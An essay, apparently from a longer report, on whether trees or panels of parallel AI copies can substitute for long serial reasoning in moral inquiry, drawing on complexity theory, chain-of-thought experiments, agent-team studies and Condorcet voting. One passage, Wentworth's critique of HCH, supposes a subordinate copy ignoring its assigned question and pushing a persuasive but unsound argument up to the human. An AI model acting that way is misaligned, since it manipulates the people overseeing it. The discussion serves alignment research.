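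Moral questions probably need many such changes of direction. Hugh began by asking about lives saved and wrongs to the dead. After a month he might have decided that he should have asked who has the right to speak for someone who has died. His three copies could answer his original questions perfectly without showing him that they were the wrong questions.

### Bureaucracies of identical people

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks anyone who has worked at a company should expect HCH to fail. He calls it an infinite bureaucracy. In his example, a business owner who doesn't know the law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from a contract. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better one. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but Wentworth knows of no general solution. He concedes that assembly lines and competitive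 markets split some problems well. But an approach that depends on splitting everything can fail at a single piece that can't be split. He introduced the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were usually kinder.

Shah and Wei Dai replied that copies of one person, unlike employees, want the same things, so they have less reason for office politics. The copies can also agree on a procedure once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wei Dai noted that economists' explanations of why organisations waste effort mostly depend on people having different interests.

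Reasoners who share the same interests can still find it hard to explain things to one another. One participant in the discussion described a household early in the Covid pandemic whose members trusted one another completely and still spent hours a week negotiating what each could do. They solved this by charging a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home. A price works when people can measure the harms in one unit. Hugh's copies have no agreed unit for comparing lives with broken promises, so they must explain themselves at length or leave things out.

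Wentworth also worries that a copy far down the tree might ignore the question he was given and send back an alarming argument that Hugh urgently needs to hear. If the argument is persuasive enough, each copy passes it upwards, whether or not it is sound. With billions of copies, Hugh may receive the most persuasive argument any of them came up with. Nobody can check a moral argument as reliably as a proof, and a copy who finds one convincing has reason to think that Hugh will too.

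The copies also share Hugh's blind spots. If Immanuel Kant had filled such a tree with copies of himself, a copy who asked whether women belonged in civil society would have got Kant's answer. The questions might have exposed a contradiction in his views, but every copy would have started from the same ones. Christiano's hope for HCH depends on choosing a human who is "suitably prudent and wise". Different people could fill the nodes instead, but they would disagree about what matters and might misunderstand each other's messages, which would lose much of the advantage Shah and Wei Dai saw in using copies.

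## What breadth can replace in computation, and at what cost

Christiano's definition of HCH doesn't limit the number of copies or account for the resources they use. Complexity theorists study how much time, memory and hardware a calculation needs, and for decades they have asked which long calculations many processors can shorten and how many processors that takes.

### Following slips from box to box

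Suppose a warehouse has 100,000 numbered boxes, each holding a slip of paper with the number of another box. A clerk opens box 1, goes to the box listed on its slip, and continues until she has followed 1,024 slips. (Programmers call such slips pointers.) She can't know which box comes tenth until she has opened the ninth, so extra clerks seem unable to help.

The clerks would help a great deal if one stood at every box. Each clerk reads the number in the box that her slip leads to and replaces the number on her own slip with it. Every slip now leads two steps ahead. When the clerks repeat this, the slips lead four steps ahead, then eight, and after ten rounds the slip in box 1 gives the number of the box 1,024 steps ahead. Ten rounds replace 1,024 steps, but the clerks make a million look-ups in total, compared with about a thousand for the lone clerk.

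A chain of pointers therefore illustrates what serial work is like, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of work has to be serial. A better illustration is a clerk who carries a notebook with fifty yes-or-no entries, changes them as she goes, and uses them to choose the next box. The shortcut still works in theory, but each clerk would have to prepare a slip for every possible state of the notebook, or about 10¹⁵ slips per box.

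Column addition is a milder case. A child adds two long numbers from right to left because each column may need a 1 carried from the column before. Two children can still share the sum. One works out the left half twice, with and without a carried 1, and keeps the correct version once the other has finished the right half. This takes little extra work because only one fact passes between the halves. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) lists binary addition among the problems that parallel machines solve very fast.

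### NC and the P-complete problems

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines the class NC as the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n. For example, 500,000 processors can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds. They add the numbers in pairs, then 250,000 of them add the results in pairs, and so on.

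Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by doing their tasks one after another. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC. The most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out whether a circuit of simple logic gates outputs on or off, given its wiring diagram and inputs. One processor can do this easily by going through the gates in order. If the circuit is wide and shallow, many processors can save time by evaluating a whole layer at once, but nobody knows a general shortcut for a circuit a million layers deep.

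Evaluating a circuit is P-complete because a parallel machine can quickly translate any problem in P into a circuit to evaluate. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore yield one for every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, so they regard P-complete problems as inherently serial.

That belief needed checking at the end of 2026, because AI systems had settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles concerns NC versus P. One result is that random numbers don't let a computer with very little memory solve more problems, but parallel machines could already quickly solve all the problems such a computer can solve.

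In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this means a formula called the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to calculate. The proof bounds the total number of operations but doesn't establish how many must be done in sequence. Leslie Valiant and three colleagues showed in 1983 that, in this algebraic setting, every efficient calculation has an efficient version with very few successive layers.

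The more famous P versus NP question was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He compared using language models to solve it with "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because there is too much to do on the way. A reader objected that AI might soon do hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether NC equals P.

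NC versus P therefore still appears to be open, and theorists' confidence that the two differ is not a proof. They also widely trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow as the puzzles get larger. Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted it, and that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% as a result.

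### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more steps in sequence and can't come from more parallel computation alone. In their Sudoku example, extra solvers speed up work on a stack of easy puzzles, where many blanks can be filled independently, but not on a single hard puzzle, where the blanks depend on one another.

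Under the paper's formal definition, a problem is inherently serial if it lies outside the class TC, which is defined using circuits with an extra kind of gate but contains the same problems as NC. Some parts of the paper's argument are much stronger than others.

"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time (P) can't be solved by shallow parallel circuits (TC), which is widely believed but unproved. It proves that in certain decision problems, where each action changes the situation for the next, even finding an approximately optimal way to choose actions is inherently serial. It also proves a limit on diffusion models, which produce an image or text by removing noise in many passes. If each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, even infinitely many passes let the model reliably solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit could solve, so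 a process can take many steps without doing much serial computation.

The conjecture is that four broad kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to a simple rule), predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. Mathematicians have shown that prediction is P-complete for some cellular automata. The argument for mathematical questions is less rigorous. School word problems resemble circuits in which each gate performs an arithmetic operation, and Liu and colleagues think it likely that harder mathematics is serial too.

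The hypothesis fits what theorists know about language models. Most are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers, however long it is. One pass therefore does little serial computation, and writing out a chain of thought adds more of it. Network depth can matter too. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers of 4,096 units.

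Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem counts as inherently serial if its worst cases are, so a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. Both points could apply to ethics. People may never need to resolve the hardest moral question anyone could construct. Approximation is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a verdict on slavery to be slightly off, as a temperature forecast can be off by two degrees and still be useful.

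They add that for problems outside P, the amount of computation usually matters more than its order. Finding the most coherent set of moral beliefs may be one of these problems.

### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) directly compares long and short chains of thought. Its task uses a graph, which can be pictured as a map of towns joined by roads. The map has two identical parts with no road between them. A model receives the roads in random order, a starting town and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination is reachable from the start. A random guess is right half the time.

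The first theorem covers the most extreme contrast and relies on a standard unproved assumption about small circuits. Under that assumption, one chain of polynomial length can solve every puzzle of this kind, but a majority vote over a polynomial number of chains does barely better than guessing on some puzzles if the length of each chain doesn't grow with the map.

One way to study chains of intermediate length is to treat a chain of thought as a traveller who can learn about a map only by asking which towns neighbour a given town. Suppose each part of the map is a single road of length 100. A traveller who asks 99 questions always finds the answer, but one who asks 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. Even the majority vote of a million such travellers would be no better than a coin toss.

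A long chain helps even when a short one could in principle reach the destination. In a "bridge" graph, a short road and a long road connect each junction to the next. If the long road is twice the length of the short one and there are many junctions, a chain a little more than twice as long as the shortest route almost always succeeds. A chain less than one and a half times as long hardly beats guessing, because it has no room for the wrong turns it will probably take. The number of these shorter chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that no one has proved real models are as restricted as the traveller.

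They tested the idea by training small four-layer language models from scratch on bridge graphs with dead ends. Some models learned to write only the shortest route, some a valid but possibly longer route, and some a full search that included the dead ends. All received the same amount of training text. With five junctions, the models that wrote out the search always found a valid route. Those trained on possibly longer routes found one 11.16% of the time, and those trained on shortest routes never did.

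The models trained on shortest routes couldn't look ahead, so they did about as well as a traveller who picks an unexplored road at random at each junction. With d junctions, such a traveller has a 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹) chance of taking the shortest route, or one in 768 for five junctions. At those odds, an operator would need about 2,300 short chains for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With ten junctions, the number of chains rises to about 2.4 million, while the full search only about doubles in length.

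Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three existing models with about 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B. The graph had two junctions, with roads of three and nine steps. All three models only guessed when they had no chain of thought and did very well with a long one. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Adding more chains helped only once each chain was long enough to make some progress. Beyond a certain length, adding chains was a better use of computation than making them longer.

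The researchers also took a model that had learned to write routes through three junctions and trained it further on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, it wrote longer chains, and its success rate had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%.

Even so, the task is not inherently serial. Deciding whether a road connects two towns is a problem in NC, and clerks in every town could solve it in a few rounds by sharing what they learned, as they did with the boxes. The short chains fail because each one starts from the beginning and contributes only its final answer. The result is therefore a warning about large panels of separate reasoners. If it takes two hours of thought to reach the consideration that decides a moral question, a million judges with an hour each may all miss it.

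### Halving a long path

However, a tree of reasoners like HCH, in which each reasoner works for polynomial time, can in principle decide any problem in PSPACE, meaning any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ states before it repeats one, so some of these problems seem to need exponentially long serial work, but the tree could handle them in a modest number of levels.

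The construction checks a path from the middle, an idea Walter Savitch used in 1970. Suppose a copy is asked whether a process gets from state A to state B in 1,024 steps. The copy proposes a midpoint M and asks two other copies whether the process gets from A to M in 512 steps and from M to B in 512. Each of those copies halves its part of the path again. After ten halvings there are 1,024 questions about whether one state leads to another in a single step, and 1,024 copies can answer them at the same time. The answers then pass back up the ten levels.

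The copy doesn't know which state is the midpoint. He could find out by running the process for 512 steps, but that is the serial work he is trying to avoid. Instead he tries every candidate and answers yes if any of them works for both halves. With 100 candidates, he has to ask 200 questions, two for each candidate, and so does every other copy above the bottom level. This leads to 200¹⁰ checks at the bottom level, or about 10²³.

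| Length of the path | Halvings | One-step checks if the midpoints are known | One-step checks with 100 candidates at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 1.6 billion |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | about 10²³ |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10⁴⁶ |

At one step a second, a single reasoner would follow the 1,024-step path in 17 minutes. A million reasoners, each making one check a second, would need about three billion years to make the tree's 10²³ checks, because the tree is quick only if it has as many reasoners as checks.

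Liu and colleagues mention a cruder method that needs even more computation, in which a parallel machine guesses a whole path at once and checks all its steps together. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the path. With 100 possibilities at each of the 1,023 intermediate points, there would be 10²⁰⁴⁶ paths to guess. Halving takes far less computation because a copy can reject half a path without looking at the other half.

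The two results are compatible because "inherently serial" means that no polynomial number of processors can shorten the work very much, while the PSPACE tree may use an exponential number. Breadth can replace depth in this sense, but the number of processors needed soon exceeds what anyone could build.

A shared record could sometimes reduce the computation needed. If the same 100 states are the candidates at every level, the copies keep asking the same 100,000 or so questions (10,000 pairs of states times ten path lengths). If they could look up one another's answers, they would need about 20 million look-ups instead of 10²³ checks. This works only when the reasoners can list all the relevant states, as the clerks could with the boxes.

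### Whether moral reflection has such stages

No one has specified moral reflection as a computation, so comparing it with this construction gives only an analogy. The analogy is useful because the construction works only under specific conditions. Each intermediate state must fit in a message, and someone must be able to check each step without seeing the others.

A woman who believes that only humans matter morally might conclude, after years of reflection, that shrimps matter too. A copy of the AI might propose a midpoint where she thinks that any animal capable of pain matters but doubts that shrimps feel any. Some copies would then examine whether reflection could lead her from her original view to that midpoint, and others whether it could lead her from the midpoint to her conclusion.

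A computer's state is a string of bits, so a message can contain all of it. But a written summary of the woman's views would probably leave out how heavily she weighs pain against loyalty to her own species, or which conclusions would strike her as absurd. Two people who fit the same summary could go on to think different things. If the copies are AI models, the summary could be very detailed, but more detail means more possible midpoints, so a list of 100 is less likely to contain the right one.

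Some of her steps are easy to check in isolation, such as the inference from "every animal that feels pain matters" and "shrimps feel pain" to "shrimps matter". Others require judgment, such as deciding that a shrimp's reaction to injury is similar enough to a dog's. A computer's program also fixes exactly one next state, whereas a reflective person could reasonably take any of several next steps. A tree might therefore find one path of reasonable steps to the conclusion that shrimps matter and another to the conclusion that they don't, which would establish what she could come to believe but not what she would or should believe.

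In a computation, if every step is correct, so is the result. Moral philosophers often also reason backward, judging the steps by the conclusion they lead to. Some who follow plausible steps to Parfit's repugnant conclusion about enormous populations decide that one of the steps must be wrong. A copy that sees only one step has no reason to reject it, because it doesn't see the conclusion.

By this analogy, parallel reasoners look more useful for checking moral reasoning than for finding it. Once one reasoner has written out a long line of thought, nobody has to guess the midpoints, so checking a 1,024-step path takes 1,024 checks instead of 10²³. A thousand copies could check a month of Claude Fable 5.2's writing in parallel, each reading about 200,000 words, and they would find any mistake that shows up within a single portion.

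## Experiments that divide the work or lengthen the thinking

If parallel reasoners are better at checking moral reasoning than at finding it, people should be able to judge an argument together even if none of them has seen all of it. Ought had tested this with human participants and no AI by the end of January 2020.

### Judging a review without reading it

In one of Ought's early trials, several people worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a more detailed trial. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it.

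The judges had not read the review. In each judgment, a judge estimated how likely a single step was to hold. A step was either a claim with its subclaims or a subclaim with its quotations. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 reviews. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the best method of combining the judgments classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that method after seeing the results, and others did worse, including one that accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones.

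Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one case, judges had to decide whether a film was about high-school activists. The critic had called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning they were immature. Other remarks showed they were older, but these were scattered through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a whole paragraph made a film sound good, but no single sentence said it was.

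Moral judgments often depend on context in the same way. Whether a joke at a funeral was cruel may depend on the teller's thirty-year friendship with the widow. A judge who reads only three quotations could easily get this wrong.

Ought expected that larger trees of claims would help. A current AI model can read the whole review, so nobody would split up a text that short. The same problem would arise with a body of evidence too large for any single reader.

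### Keeping the subquestions apart

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested splitting questions into subquestions with an early Claude model. The study used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and one of the paper's examples is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons about the dog and the pouch in one continuous text. With factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is, answers each in a fresh context (the text it can see while it writes), and then uses the answers to answer the original question. The researchers also tried an intermediate method, in which the model wrote and answered subquestions within a single context.

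| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt was biased | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Sensitivity of the final answer to mistakes added to the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

A biased prompt might include a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The last row measures whether the model relied on its written reasoning. If it did, adding mistakes to that reasoning should often change its answer.

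Writing subquestions barely lowered accuracy as long as the model kept them in one context. Separating the contexts lowered accuracy by about four points but removed most of the harm from biased prompts, because a copy that is asked only about Great Danes is not shown the user's suggestion.

This is an advantage for moral questions. A reasoner who knows that a fishing industry will close if shrimps feel pain may judge the evidence about shrimps differently from one who has been told nothing about the industry. A copy that doesn't know what depends on its answer can't argue towards a convenient conclusion, although it also can't notice an absurd one. The protection is incomplete because whoever combines the answers sees the original question and can ignore the inconvenient ones.

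### Voting against longer thinking

A different way to use many copies is to give each the whole problem and take a vote. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, compared this with letting one copy think for longer. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. The task required no special knowledge or planning, so any failure came from errors in carrying out the steps.

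Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, so the length of task it completes half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a line of reasoning with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of running about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make a line of reasoning ten times as long.

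The models did worse than this formula implies, because their accuracy fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier answers and found that models answering without written reasoning then made more new mistakes. An early error in a long moral inquiry could similarly lead to later ones. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not make more mistakes even when all the earlier answers were wrong, possibly because they worked on each new request without looking back at their old answers. Someone developing a moral view can't so easily do without her earlier conclusions.

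With written reasoning, GPT-5, then a leading model, managed to add 2,176 numbers at once, whereas without it even very large models could not reliably add more than about six.

For the vote, the researchers had a smaller model, Gemma3 12B, give many direct answers without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one chain of thought. The majority answer was only slightly better than a single direct answer and worse than the chain of thought. A vote can't produce the right total if hardly any of the individual answers are right, which is also why short chains failed on the maps of towns and roads.

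Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The experiment shows that repeating an entire task many times can be a poor substitute for dividing it or thinking it through. It doesn't show that the task needed a long chain, since addition is easy to divide in principle, and ten copies could each add a tenth of the list.

### Why the shortest answer often wins

Voting does much better in mathematics. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, had three reasoning models attempt each of 400 competition problems five times. DeepSeek-R1, one of the three, was right on 85.0% of individual attempts. Taking the most common of its five answers raised this to 89.2%. Taking the shortest attempt did almost as well, at 89.0%. The longest attempt was right 78.2% of the time.

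Dinardi and colleagues let each attempt run to its natural end and chose among the attempts afterwards, so their results do not show that limiting how long a model thinks would improve its answers. Even when two attempts were both correct, the longer one usually contained a higher density of words such as "maybe" and "wait". Length was probably a sign that the attempt was going badly.

Choosing the shortest attempt saves time, because an operator can stop the other four as soon as one finishes. It also works when answers can't be counted as votes, as with computer programs or moral essays, which are unlikely to match word for word. On programming problems, though, the gains were small, and one model did slightly worse. In ethics, a quick and confident answer might be a common prejudice that the model has not examined.

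### When a team beats one agent

Copies can also do different parts of a job and pass messages to each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agent here is a language model that can also act, for instance by searching the web. In the first kind of team, a coordinator directed the work, and in the second, the agents talked among themselves. The third kind had both a coordinator and discussion among the agents, and in the fourth, the agents worked alone until a program combined their results.

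| Task | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In finance, a single agent scored 0.349 out of 1, and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631. The team did better because its members could look into several sources at once. A single agent had to follow them up in turn and often didn't get far with any.

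In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to make an object from materials it already had. To build a stone wall, it looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two had almost nothing useful to do, but the team still used part of its budget on messages between agents.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement about the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team got less than an agent working alone. A society with plentiful AI labour could give every copy the full budget. This might remove some of the losses, but it wouldn't give the agent checking the inventory anything more to contribute.

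The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked alone, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for the single agent.

Using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already complete more than 45% of a set of tasks. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones would pass that mark more often. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the effort. Eight is far fewer than a million copies, but the study measured the resources needed to build an application, not the most that a larger team could achieve.

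### A tree that writes its own questions

The recent system most like HCH is DOLORES, which *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* introduced in May 2026. It is a scaffold, a program that organises calls to a language model. To find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" had seen the most tie-breaks, it might call the model to identify the city, start a new copy of itself to list the courts, and use ordinary code to pick the highest count. The new copy can split its own question further.

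DOLORES scored 24.8% higher on average than the best rival scaffold, across four tests and three models. It used 12.9 times as many tokens, but spread them over many threads, each of which did much less reasoning than a rival's. The researchers also gave the strongest rivals a similar number of tokens to spend on repeated attempts and took a majority vote. This changed the rivals' scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES, which splits up the questions instead of repeating them, still did better.

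The separate contexts that reduced accuracy in 2023 helped here. The earlier questions were short enough for a model to handle in one pass, but on these questions the other scaffolds often gave up early or invented facts.

However, people had supplied an important part of the method. For each test, the researchers worked out how to split up a few similar problems and gave DOLORES five to ten examples. Without these, its scores with one of the models fell by 70% on average. General advice on how to split a problem made the scores even lower than no advice.

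This fits Harth's suspicion that finding the next good question is most of the work in hard thinking. The models were fairly small, at up to 70 billion parameters, and a stronger one might need fewer examples. But people may have no good examples to give for a moral question that nobody knows how to approach. The researchers could also verify the answers in all four tests, and they left subjective and ambiguous language for future work.

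### Thinking for longer than in training

A model may not be able to make good use of a very long line of thought. For example, a model that never spent more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training might gain nothing from a million. James Tillman, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026), uses "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving as it spends more computation on a task than it did in training.

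Tillman describes this ability with two numbers, a ceiling and a slope. Let N be the level of computation per task that covers 99% of the training effort. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which more computation stops helping. The slope is the rate of improvement beyond N divided by the rate predicted by the earlier trend, so a slope of ½ means that each increase in computation brings half the expected gain.

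AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in training but could make good use of a minute in a tournament. For language models, Tillman relies partly on *The Markovian Thinker*, an experiment in which a model repeatedly wrote a stretch of reasoning, deleted all but the last 4,000 tokens and carried on. The model kept improving on competition mathematics as it reasoned well past the length used in training, while a model trained in the usual way levelled off. This is encouraging for month-long reasoning, since Claude Fable 5.2 would have to drop or summarise its earlier text hundreds of times.

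Longer thinking may still help an AI model less than it helps a person. Tillman cites Toby Ord's analysis of how performance improves with extra thinking, in which Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to match the improvement people got from thinking ten times as long. Its successor, Opus 4.6, needed about 46 times as many. The margins of error are large, but the figures are a reason not to treat a year's worth of words from a model as a year of human thought.

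Tillman thinks compute extrapolation probably works best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking. A mathematician can build on a useful lemma once she has proved it, and a hacker can tell when she has got into a server. After a month of moral reflection, a reasoner may hold very different views from those it started with and have no comparable way to tell whether it has learned something or drifted. If Tillman is right, the lack of a checker in ethics is a problem for long chains of thought as well as for parallel work.

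His evidence about commercial models is circumstantial, because the leading companies don't publish how much computation they use on each training task. He is also unsure how much very large teams will add. He thinks they could extend compute extrapolation, mainly because a user can't wait months for one agent, and extra agents are easier to supply than extra speed. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but Noam Brown, a researcher there, attributed little of the agents' effectiveness to their number.

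### Four thousand mathematics problems at once

OpenAI used parallel work in a simpler way to produce the mathematical results it released on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to a single agent. Each agent could work on a different problem, so the agents did not have to divide a proof between them.

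OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If each of the 4,000 attempts had lasted three hours, a single agent would have needed 500 days to make them all, while 4,000 agents working in parallel would have needed three hours.

Fewer than one problem in ten led to a published group of results. That rate is good if someone can tell the successes from the failures. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Chen reports OpenAI's warning that some results without such a proof may contain errors, but mathematicians can look for these errors too, and agree when they have found one.

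### What is left without a proof checker

An operator could just as easily send 4,000 moral questions to 4,000 agents. Suppose that 400 of the answers were right, and that the people checking them were about as reliable as Ought's judges under the less strict method, who accepted half of the true claims and a third of the false ones. A perfect proof checker would accept no wrong answers, but these people would accept 1,200 wrong ones and 200 right ones, so only one accepted answer in seven would be right.

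The comparison assumes that moral questions have right answers, and AI judges might be much better than Ought's participants. But adding more agents would not improve the proportion of accepted answers that are right. Ten times as many agents would produce 2,000 accepted right answers and 12,000 accepted wrong ones, and people would need another way to tell them apart.

Some of the advantage carries over, because some parts of moral inquiry can be checked. Agents can investigate factual questions, such as how many lives a change in organ-donation law would save. They can also look for proofs that a set of moral principles is inconsistent, as philosophers have done in population ethics. A computer can check such a proof, although the proof won't show which principle to give up.

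Searching for counterexamples is another promising case. A thousand agents could look for situations in which a proposed principle leads to an appalling verdict. People can often recognise such a situation immediately, even if they would never have thought of it. They may still disagree about what to do next, since some philosophers accept even the repugnant conclusion and keep the theory that implies it.

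## Voting among many AI moral judges

The simplest remedy for unreliable checkers is to use more of them. In the example of 4,000 moral questions, checkers accepted half of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, so one in seven of the accepted answers was right. Suppose 101 such checkers read each answer, make their mistakes independently, and pass it if at least 42 of them approve. They would pass about 385 of the 400 right answers and about 185 of the 3,600 wrong ones, so about two in three of the passed answers would be right.

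The improvement comes entirely from counting the checkers' votes, since no individual checker has become better at ethics. It would disappear if all 101 made the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result about majority voting in 1785. He assumed that judges choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each judge has a probability p above one half of choosing it. He also assumed that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

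For an odd number n of judges, that chance is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Take p = 0.6 and three judges. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 judges the figure is about 0.979.

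A large panel can be very accurate even if each judge is only slightly better than a coin flip. When 10,001 judges are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is worse than a coin flip, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three judges and 2.1% of the time with 101.

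In 2001 the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options. Each judge must be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, but need not be right more than half the time. If the panel is large enough, the option with the most votes is almost sure to be correct. Suppose each judge picks the correct option of three with probability 0.40 and the others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. A single judge is wrong 60% of the time, but the option with the most votes among 1,000 judges is correct about 97% of the time.

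### Judges who share mistakes

AI judges who learned from much the same text are unlikely to err independently. To see what this costs, score a judge 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict. Let v be the variance of one judge's score, and let r be the error correlation, which is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average score of n judges has variance

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

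The average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation r | 9 judges | 1,000 judges | 1 million judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

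A thousand copies with an error correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two independent votes, and another 999,000 copies add almost nothing.

Judges can have correlated errors even if they never copy one another. Suppose AI judges are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of moral questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where a common prejudice misleads them. On any given question, each judge errs independently. Overall, each judge is right 78% of the time, and two judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.34 because both do badly on the same questions. A majority vote among a million judges would get practically all of the first group right and practically all of the second group wrong, for a total of about 80%, only two percentage points better than a single judge. On the questions where the prejudice misleads them, voting reduces the chance of a right answer from 30% to almost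 zero.

### Measured correlations in AI panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6.

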